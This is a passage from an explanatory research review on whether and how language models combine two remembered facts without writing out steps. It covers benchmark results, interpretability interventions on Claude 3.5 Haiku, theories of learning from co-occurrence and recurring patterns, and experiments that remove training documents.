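They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing from the name in the question. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics, but she is American, so a model could name the right host country without knowing her birth year. They removed the University of Washington because its name gives away its country. To catch less obvious cases, they asked two language models to guess each country from the name alone and dropped the question if either succeeded.

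About 100,000 candidate questions remained. The search for shared documents cut these to about 32,000. The researchers then removed many questions of the most common type, which left 7,232.

To exclude guesses, they used shortened prompts like those of Biran and colleagues and dropped a question from a model's score if the model still answered it correctly. They also dropped questions where the model's reply listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity before the answer. The score for the remaining questions is called latent composability:

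latent composability = questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer right ÷ questions with both single facts right

This is an estimate of c. Yang and colleagues measured it for 41 models, and the two best overall scored as follows:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

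When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it got 92.8 per cent of the questions right, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its low overall score.

The average is not very informative, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. The search for shared documents removed most of the others. The figure of over 80 per cent therefore comes from only those 166 questions, 123 of which ask for a national anthem.

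Qwen 2 72B, an open Chinese model, correctly answered one question that required two facts but failed another. It could state that the Royal University of Law and Economics is in Cambodia and that Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach", and it named the anthem when asked for that of the university's country. It could also state that Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature, but when asked who won the prize the year Nyenrode was founded, it answered Albert Camus.

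### Why countries work better than years

Documents missed by the search can't explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points. Yang and colleagues made an extra check with Google Search, which covers roughly 400 billion documents. For the five models that still had enough country questions to score, latent composability fell by an average of only 3 per cent of its previous value.

The difference seems to begin at the first hop. In Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt meant to make the model name what the state represented. The model named the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. If the model doesn't form a clear representation of 1984, it can't use that year in the second hop.

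It is less clear why that representation forms for countries. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries more often appear already combined in training text. An article may mention a person's birthplace and then the country's language or currency, and predicting such text would train a network to work out the country even when it isn't named. They stress that this is untested for pretraining. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. Its small models, trained on invented biographies, could answer two-hop questions only about people who had appeared in two-hop statements during pretraining. If the same is true of natural text, the ability to combine facts would itself depend on which facts are combined in training documents.

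Models might instead rely on indirect association. A Cambodian university and the Cambodian anthem may never appear in the same document, but the documents about each contain many of the same names, places and Khmer words. A network could link the two through this shared vocabulary without identifying Cambodia. A business school founded in 1946 and the winner of that year's literature prize have much less in common. Both pairs would have a direct co-occurrence count of zero, so the SOCRATES filter can't distinguish them. Researchers can help separate indirect association from composition by changing the bridge inside the network and checking whether the answer changes with it.

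### Two routes to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so the model could have linked them directly without identifying Texas.

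A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes a network hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for part of the model. It has 30 million components, called features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They traced how strongly the active features influenced each other and the output, then grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step path.

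Because the diagram describes the replacement model, they tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals, while the Texas features hardly changed.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model completed the Dallas prompt with "Sacramento". A link from Dallas to Austin, direct or indirect, would not produce that answer, so the model must have used the state in the second hop.

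The experiment therefore shows that a model can compose facts even when a shortcut exists, and that both processes can contribute to the same answer, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. A strong artificial signal for California might override a shortcut that normally contributes most to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. Their result shows that a two-step path exists in one model for one question, and the model may answer other questions differently.

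### Newer models and longer chains

The claim that c rises as models improve had little support in 2024. In SOCRATES, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. Later models have done much better on a test that chains facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86.

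Other questions use a number to identify a state by the order in which it joined the United States, or a person by the year they won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar. A question with a third hop might ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. Numbers make good bridges because they connect things that nobody has a reason to write about together. The test also avoids facts that a model could treat as a single name, such as "the 17th US president". Guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

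| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All models were at or near chance on four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include help from filler tokens, which were the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but the network does more computation as it processes them. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two hops and 18 per cent on three, and Opus 4 scored 17 per cent on two and 5 per cent on three. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, from 45 to 51 per cent. Answers given after filler still count as latent inferences because the model writes no steps.

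Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored about 6 per cent on SOCRATES when the bridge was a year. The tests differ too much to compare the scores directly, but Gemini 3 Pro's score makes it unlikely that numerical bridges are a permanent obstacle for language models.

Scores depend strongly on which facts are tested. On only the questions about elements and the order in which states joined the union, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53 per cent. Gemini may know more about award winners. A single figure for a model's two-hop ability is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of questions. The newer test also has few question types.

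Gemini's scores are also uncertain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's hidden reasoning. The test started the model's reply for it and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning was returned with it, but some reasoning might still have gone unreported. The failure on four-hop questions makes this less likely, since a model that was writing out its steps should have answered those too.

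Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy drops abruptly at four hops. If it had a 60 per cent chance of joining each further fact correctly, it would get 36 per cent of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34 per cent, and 22 per cent of four-hop questions, but it got fewer of those. One explanation is that the network runs out of layers, because each hop depends on the result of the one before it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two to four hops and found that the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

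Open models show a similar decline. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains from 30 kinds of Wikidata facts and scored each model only on chains in which it knew every fact. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions, but at most 12 per cent of four-hop questions. Some of the correct answers could have come from shortcuts. The researchers removed chains in which Wikidata directly links entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but they did not search for documents that mention such entities together. One example question is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and any biography of Steven Spielberg is likely to mention both the film and the year.

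The same models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt supplied the facts, even when it used invented names and included 16 irrelevant chains. They evidently can join two facts without writing anything down, but they often fail when they have to retrieve the facts from their weights.

Even simple chains of inference seem to require a fairly large model. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models were near chance on two-hop questions about birth years. Only the largest, with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, got about half right, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

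OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, goes further. On 24 newly written prompts it did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, every time. One of them starts from a city and asks for the longest river through it, then for the capital farthest downstream on that river. It continues to the inventor after whom that capital's airport takes its name, counts the letters in the surname, and ends with the element that has this atomic number. Both models had to answer immediately, and the same question was also put with its first steps already solved:

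| Where the chain starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy falls with every step added to the front of the chain. This decline is expected if Astra combines separate facts, whereas a memorized link between Belgrade and the element would not produce it by itself. The evidence comes from only one question, though, with 20 to 50 attempts per version.

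Broader tests also support this view. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares Astra with GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of tasks without written reasoning. On one that requires looking up a chain of up to ten items, GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent and Astra scored 100 per cent. A lookup task need not involve recalling learned facts, so this is evidence about chaining in general. The study also estimates Astra's time horizon, the length of human task it completes half the time, at between 8 minutes and an hour. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon at about three minutes, with the figure doubling roughly once a year.

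Astra's improvement may have little to do with its training documents. Fortune (2026) describes reports that the model has a looped architecture, which passes information through some layers more than once. That could give it several chances to retrieve a fact and use it in the next step. OpenAI researchers objected that the reports caused undue alarm and said the company had limited the use of looping. If looping accounts for the gain, two models with identical training documents could differ widely in the inferences they make without writing them out.

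### Training data that outsiders can't search

Most of the strongest results come from closed models, whose developers do not publish their training data, so a sceptic can always say that some unpublished document contained the missing link. For this reason, Karmim and colleagues consider it impossible to diagnose the cause of two-hop failures in such models, and the same applies to successes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might have trained on text generated from a database like Wikidata, which could state the combined facts outright. They think this unlikely for the models they tested, because such training should have produced much higher scores.

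Careful question design partly answers this objection. A document that mentions both Tesla and radon surely exists, but it gives no reason to pick radon over the other elements that appear in documents about Tesla. To teach the answer directly, a document would have to state that Tesla's age at death matches radon's atomic number. The test that includes this question uses many people's ages at death to identify elements, as well as the winners of an Oscar or a Nobel Prize in a particular year. Ordinary documents are unlikely to cover more than a few of these combinations.

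This reply works well against memorized answers and links between particular entities. It works less well against the possibility that developers trained their models on many puzzles of the same form. Such training would not supply the answers, but it might teach a model to combine facts it would otherwise keep separate. The scores would then show that the model can combine facts, but not that ordinary pretraining was enough to produce that ability.

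Yang and colleagues indexed all the text used to train OLMo 7B, which let them check every training sequence, and tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. They found 110 questions for which the model learned both single facts at some point, its answers never appeared to be guesses, and no training sequence contained both the first entity and the answer. The model answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both single facts.

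One question was about the anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. OLMo's training data repeatedly paired the university with the Philippines, and the Philippines with "Lupang Hinirang", before the model could answer. Indirect association remains possible here too, since the question is about a country and its anthem. But this order of learning is what we would expect if the model combined the two facts, and no training sequence contained both the university and the anthem, so the model could not have learned a direct shortcut between them.

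## The view that models learn forms of inference from recurring patterns

A third view is that a network learns to join two facts from text that repeatedly shows the same kind of step. This would explain how it comes to join facts at all, which the 13 questions that OLMo 7B got right don't. Newspapers and encyclopedias contain many sentences about a film's director and her husband, or a novel's author and his second wife. A network that predicts thousands of them may learn to go from any work to its maker, and from the maker to a spouse. It could then get from Imagine to Ono even if no document mentioned both.

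In the formula for combining facts, c was the chance that a model joins two facts it knows. On this view, c itself depends on the training text:

c ≈ g(how often the training text shows this kind of step)

In its strongest form, the view holds that g rises from near zero to near one, and that it doesn't matter whether the training text ever showed the inference step for the entities in the question. If so, another thousand documents about painters and their husbands should improve a model's answer about "Imagine", even though none of them mentions the song, Lennon or Ono.

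### Overlapping groups of related things

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the "locality of experience" to explain why writing out steps helps a model. Locality means that each document covers a small group of closely related things, and the groups overlap. For example, an encyclopedia page about France names the capital, and the page about Paris describes the city's climate, but the page about France rarely describes the climate of Paris.

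Suppose that A influences B and B influences C, and that documents show A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Let each variable be yes or no, and let each match the one before it 95 per cent of the time. If A is yes, C is yes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

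Prystawski and colleagues prove that an idealized model gets closer to the true probability by working through B than by estimating it directly. Their model balances fitting the data against spreading its guesses evenly. For pairs that appear together, its estimate is a blend of the true probability and an even guess of 0.5. A and C never appear together, so its direct estimate for them stays at 0.5. If the blend gives 80 per cent weight to the true probability, the model estimates each link at 0.86 instead of 0.95, and going through B gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76.

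The proof assumes that the pairs a model has seen do not improve its direct estimate for an unseen pair. This assumption rules out latent inference, so the experiments are more informative than the proof. Prystawski and colleagues generated ten random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small language model on a million samples from each. Each sample listed the values of one variable and its near neighbours, but no sample contained both members of any of 25 strongly related pairs. The researchers then gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and asked it to predict the value of the other.

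The model was more accurate when it first wrote out other variables than when it answered immediately. It chose these variables itself and did about as well as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing out irrelevant variables didn't help. Writing steps also made little difference when samples contained nearly all the variables, or when they grouped variables that hardly influenced each other. The steps were unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in local samples, because immediate answers were already almost perfect.

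For latent inference, these results look closer to the co-occurrence view, since the model needed written steps mainly for pairs it had never seen together. However, its immediate answers about those pairs differed from the overall rate at which the second variable is "yes". Their average squared distance from that base rate was about 0.115, compared with 0.134 when the model worked through the ideal steps. The model may have made part of the inference without writing it out, although the distance doesn't show whether the answers moved in the right direction.

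The way the model chose its steps fits the pattern view better. None of its training samples was a worked solution, yet with local samples, the variables it wrote fully accounted for the connection between the pair 70 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the samples grouped the wrong variables. It had evidently learned from overlapping samples which neighbour to mention next. With written steps, it closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens, whereas a model that saw nearly complete samples, including the 25 pairs, needed over three times as much training to answer equally well without steps.

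### Patterns that repeat within one passage

Language models can also learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is a clear case of a general form of inference, because it works on items that were not in the model's training data. Ordinary text rarely contains a series of solved examples, so models must learn the skill from something else in it.

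Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that burstiness in training data leads models to learn from examples in their input. Data is bursty when a name or word tends to appear several times in one passage and then not for a long while. They tested this by training models on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could either look back for the label or recall it from earlier training. In the main test, the characters were unfamiliar and their labels arbitrary, so the model could find the right label only by looking back.

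The model did better on this test when more of its training sequences were bursty. It also improved when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. The same changes made it worse at recalling labels from its weights.

A model learned both to memorize characters and to look back for labels only when some characters were much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the item ranked x is proportional to 1/x^α. When α was 0, all characters were equally common, and the model looked back but memorized almost nothing. When α was 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, it memorized the ten most common characters and still looked back for the labels of unfamiliar ones. It never memorized the rare characters. If text works the same way, the co-occurrence view could be right about famous entities, while rare ones could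 lead a model to learn general procedures. Chan, Santoro and colleagues also found that older recurrent networks trained on the same data never learned to look back, so the network's design matters too.

For real text, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, point to a looser kind of repetition. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small model for a single step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped it predict the last token of the later one:

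strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

They then broke the strongest structures by replacing the last token of the later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models, an early family from OpenAI, on the altered text. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens in random places. The test covered nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a phrase, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. These are the average scores in percentage points above chance:

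| Text used for further training | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Parallel structures broken | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |

Breaking the structures cut the score by an average of 51 per cent across these three models and a smaller one, while random replacements cut it by less than 2 per cent. The loss from breaking the structures was 52 per cent in GPT-2 Medium but 38 per cent in the largest model, so it may be smaller still in today's models.

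Exact repetition explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases intact and broke only the other structures, the average score still fell by 38 per cent, and the score for copying fell by 82 per cent. Training on one kind of pattern seems to help with another. The models could still do the tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, so they had lost only the ability to work out the task from the prompt.

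The experiment started from models that had already learned to use examples, and the random tokens also taught them that patterns in a passage don't continue. The results are therefore better evidence that parallel structures maintain in-context learning than that they create it. Some tasks may not require such structures. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (2024) presents theory and small experiments in which co-occurring pairs, such as the city and country in "Beijing is the capital of China", are enough for in-context learning.

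### Documents that show how to do something

In-context learning draws on the prompt, but models also solve problems from their training alone. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that mattered for these problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations.

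Using influence functions, which are only approximate, they estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had raised or lowered the probability of each reply. The two kinds of question depended on different documents:

| | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 7B model | 55% of questions | 7.4% of questions |
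| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 35B model | 30% of questions | None |
| Influence of one document on different questions | Mostly unrelated | Often similar within a type of problem |
| Influence of a typical document | Usually larger, but varies between questions | Usually smaller and steadier |
| Overrepresented sources | Wikipedia, trivia | Mathematics, code, StackExchange |

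The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method, such as a JavaScript function that calculates a slope by dividing the difference in y by the difference in x. Documents that explained the slope calculation in code or formulas ranked among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one. When Ruis and colleagues tested similar-looking control questions that required no reasoning, most of the overlap in influence between questions disappeared. Some of the overlap did seem to come from how the steps were formatted.

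The five million documents hold 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the models' training data, so the sample may have missed influential documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, in documents that were not among the 500 most influential.

A bigger limitation of the study as evidence about latent inference is that the models wrote out their working, and the influence scores cover the whole reply. A document would score highly just for showing how to set out a slope calculation. The study therefore shows where written methods may come from, but an answer given without steps could depend on different documents.

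Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* They applied influence functions to fine-tuning examples and found that mathematics and code examples each helped with the other subject. Hard mathematics problems helped most across the two subjects, while easy programming tasks helped most with code. To check this, they replaced the easy mathematics problems in a set of 17,000 worked solutions with harder ones, replaced the hard programming tasks with easier ones, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 20 per cent, and its score on a coding test rose from 33.8 to 35.3 per cent.

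The evidence was weaker in a model with 14 billion weights, which gained only three points on the 2024 competition. On the 2025 competition, it gained ten points with either these replacements or the opposite ones. Kou and colleagues have shown that skills can transfer between subjects, but it isn't clear that the difficulty of the examples explains the gains.

An experiment can rule out the influence of entities by training on text that contains none. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on sequences generated by simple rules, such as correctly nested brackets, and then trained them to find one item in a list of 30 pairs and return its partner. Training on the brackets first raised accuracy from 10 per cent to 98 per cent. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed the rule.

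Jiang and colleagues also briefly trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on rule-based sequences before training them on ordinary text. This warm-up made up only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training tokens, but the models then needed only 55 per cent of the usual amount of web text to predict it as well as usual. Since the sequences don't refer to anything in the world, co-occurrence of entities can't explain the improvement. This is good causal evidence that models learn reusable operations from patterns. But finding an item in a list and predicting text more efficiently are both quite different from joining two remembered facts, which the researchers did not test.

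### Frequency, position and then the right answer

Comparing two things from memory, without writing out the steps, is closer to joining two remembered facts. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, gave models prompts such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but France appears about three times as often in the training corpus they used. A model that picks the more frequent name, or the first name in the prompt, will output France.

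To tell these habits apart, they tested every pair in both orders and fitted an equation to the model's choices at each stage of training:

P(picks first entity) = σ(w₀ + w₁ log(count₁ / count₂) + w₂ log(value₁ / value₂))

Here σ converts any number into a probability, the counts are mentions of each entity so far, and the values are the true areas. The weight w₀ measures any preference for a position in the prompt. The researchers then removed one term at a time. The more this worsened the equation's predictions, the more they took the model to rely on that term. They had also tried including how often the two entities appear together, but the best equation included only frequency, position and value.

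They trained models with 163 million weights on natural text mixed with different amounts of correct comparison sentences. The total was about a billion tokens, which each model read twice in 7,560 steps:

| Share of comparison sentences | Favours the more frequent entity | Favours a position | Gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fades by step 1,000 | To the end of training | Never emerges |
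| 0.01% | Fades by step 1,000 | To the end of training | Never emerges |
| 0.1% | Fades by step 1,000 | Briefly | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Fades by step 1,000 | Not seen | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The models began to learn the task somewhere between 100,000 and a million tokens of comparisons, as the pattern view predicts. This also looks more like a threshold than the steady rise in factual recall as pair counts increase.

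The models might have memorized the comparisons, so Chan, Huang and colleagues trained another model on comparison sentences that left out 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs. It learned to compare these pairs about as well as the others, which rules out simple memorization. But each country still appeared in about 170 other comparisons, and the model could have used those to rank the countries by size without recalling any areas from elsewhere in its training data.

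The early preference for frequent entities came mainly from the natural text, which usually has a Zipfian distribution in which a few countries account for most mentions. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the preference became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the comparison sentences too. With both balanced, the right answers emerged earliest and most strongly. For people's birth years, balancing the comparison sentences mattered more, possibly because natural text mentions the people so rarely. Balancing also changes the topics in the training text, which could account for some of the effect.

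These results seem to conflict with the picture experiments, in which a skewed distribution helped models memorize. But those models memorized only the most common characters, whereas comparing two countries requires some knowledge of both. Even late in training on Zipfian text, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2, an open family trained on trillions of tokens with no added comparison sentences. At the earliest available checkpoint of the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Those 15 included eight of the nine versions in which the correct answer was the smaller or earlier entity, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 32-billion model began to compare countries by area after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion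 model after about a trillion. The two smaller models never did. At the end of this training stage, the four models were right about 61, 65, 74 and 85 per cent of the time, from smallest to largest.

Small models may get a comparison wrong even when they can give the right numbers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* finds that surface cues predict the choices of models with 7 to 8 billion weights better than the models' numerical estimates do. The choices of models with 32 billion weights followed their estimates more closely when those estimates were more reliable. Writing a chain of thought made the choices of models of every size follow their estimates more closely, which suggests that comparing the numbers without writing is harder than recalling them.

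### What counts as the same step

The main weakness of the pattern view is that nobody has a general way to count how often training documents demonstrate a given inference step. To count how often two names appear together, a researcher needs the names and a rule for what counts as a document. To count demonstrations of a step, the researcher must first decide which steps are the same. For a question about a performer's spouse, the researcher might count only sentences about musicians, include phrases like "the director and her husband", or include any sentence that goes from a thing to a person to another person. A narrow definition finds little except near copies of the question, while a broad one finds examples in almost every document, so someone could explain nearly any success or failure by choosing the definition afterward.

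The experiments avoid the problem in ways that don't work for a whole corpus. Chan, Huang and colleagues counted only sentences that matched the wording of their test exactly, and did not count comparisons in OLMo-2's training text. Their threshold therefore applies to one small model and one template. Chen and colleagues measure the similarity between phrases numerically, but their measure depends on what helps a particular model, and a shared year or line break can score as highly as a shared form of reasoning.

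Measures of this kind can also reflect how a question is presented rather than the method used to answer it. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. They compared the directions in which training on each set would shift a model's weights, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated directions. Different tasks with the same kind of format scored about 0.4, while the same questions in different kinds of format scored about 0. This makes similarity in training a poor definition of "the same step". It doesn't overturn the findings of Ruis and colleagues, because they measured how pretraining documents affect a model's replies, and this study compared fine-tuning examples.

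The view predicts that if documents show an inference step with some entities, a model should get better at that step with entities those documents never mention, though not by how much. The country experiment only partly tests this, because every country in the held-out pairs also appeared in other comparisons. That overlap could matter, since the small models of Karmim and colleagues answered two-hop questions only about people who had appeared in two-hop statements. A stricter test would leave some countries out of the comparison sentences entirely, state their areas in separate documents, and check whether the model can still compare them.

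## Does a model lose a fact when the documents mentioning both entities are removed?

A model can only combine two facts if it has learned both, so it matters how it learns each one. Models recall a single fact more accurately when more training documents mention both of its entities. But common and rare facts also differ in other ways, so this correlation alone can't show that those documents cause the higher accuracy.

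In a retraining intervention, experimenters remove the documents that mention both France and Paris, train the model again and check whether it still names the capital. France is as famous as before and its capital is as easy to guess, so a change in the model's answer should come from the change in the text. The removed documents also contain other information, so these experiments need controls.

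### An estimate without retraining

Training a large model twice is expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the effect of co-occurrence from existing models and one they trained themselves. They studied 32 BERT-type models, an older design that fills in a missing word. They wanted to know how often such a model names whatever appears most often in the same sentence as the subject, regardless of what the prompt asks.

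To find out, they added prompts that call for a different answer. Safari appears most often with Apple, so "Apple" is a good answer to "Safari is a product of", but not to "Safari was sold to". They then compared each subject's most frequent companion with the runner-up, using a standard formula for adjusting for other variables:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here X is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model names that object, and Z is the number of sentences that mention both, grouped into five ranges. The term do(X) means setting X instead of observing it. The effect is the difference in Y between setting X to true and setting it to false.

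For BERT-base, the effect was 18.5 percentage points. Across 25 similar models, it ranged from almost zero for people's occupations to 58 points for products' manufacturers. It was close to zero in models with random weights, as expected. But it was only 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model trained on the same text as BERT, so the documents alone don't determine how strongly a model relies on co-occurrence.

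The formula works only if no unmeasured variable influences both co-occurrence and the model's answers. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. For example, their estimate is too high if the entity that appears most often with a subject is also the easiest to guess from the subject's name.

### Replacing documents between two checkpoints

Kandpal and colleagues did retrain a model, and it lost much of its accuracy on trivia questions that had previously had many relevant documents, though it also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps than the original. *Rewriting History* makes a closer comparison by repeating only a short stretch of training. The researchers used OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion weights, and proceeded in four steps:

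1. They chose facts of 12 kinds, such as capitals and manufacturers, that the model learned between two checkpoints. A fact qualified if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at the second of the two, and still right at a much later one.
2. They searched the text between those checkpoints for documents containing the exact names of both the subject and the object.
3. They replaced these documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training, almost always of exactly the same length.
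4. They trained again from the earlier checkpoint, with the same settings and the other documents in the same order. They did this five times, because even runs on identical data give slightly different results.

A harsher version replaced every document that mentioned either entity. These were the four experiments:

| Model | Training steps repeated | Facts tested | Documents replaced if they mention both entities | Documents replaced if they mention either |
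|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion weights | 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7 billion weights | 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Removing the documents that mentioned both entities lowered accuracy in all four experiments, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer to that kind of question. Removing every mention of either entity prevented learning completely.

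The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, moving documents that mentioned both entities earlier in training. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner.

General damage to the model doesn't explain the drop, since accuracy on all the other facts barely changed. The drop was also similar when the replacement documents expressed the same relation between other entities. Documents about other countries and their capitals evidently don't make up for the loss of documents about France and Paris, at least over a few hundred steps.

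What kept accuracy so far above the baseline is less clear. The researchers suggest several possible sources, which the experiment can exclude only in part:

| Possible source of the remaining accuracy | Can the experiment exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Earlier documents that mention both entities | Not as a contributor |
| Chains of documents that link the two entities through others | No |
| Documents about similar terms, such as "French" and "Parisian" | Not as a contributor |
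| Documents that state the fact but that the search missed | No |

Earlier documents are a strong candidate for explaining how a model can still learn a fact after the documents mentioning both entities are removed. In the experiments with the larger model, the edited text made up only 5 to 7 per cent of what the model had read by then, so it may already have been close to learning many of the facts. But neither earlier documents nor documents about similar terms were probably enough by themselves, because removing all recent mentions of either entity suppressed learning. This evidence isn't conclusive, since that removal replaced between 28 and 53 per cent of all the tokens, and a model might also lose half-learned facts when the names stop appearing.

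The search matched exact names, so it probably missed some documents that state the fact. It also caught many useless ones, because only a fraction of the documents that mention both entities contain enough information to answer the question.

The researchers repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, which often don't concern a pair of entities. They used a keyword search to find the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question and replaced them. Accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points but again stayed well above the baseline. The effect is therefore also incomplete when documents are chosen by keyword search instead of by counting pairs of names.

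### Deleting sentences from a Persian corpus

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, edited the data for a much longer stretch of training. They took a model trained on English text and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to keep it from forgetting. They wanted to know whether the model could use in Persian the facts it had learned in English, so they had to keep it from learning those facts directly from the Persian text.

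The test covered 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as the city where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model chose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones. A model trained on no Persian text got 26.0 per cent right, so that score is the baseline instead of the 20 per cent expected by chance.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian when wrong in English |
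|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Complete | None | 46.6% | 32.1% |
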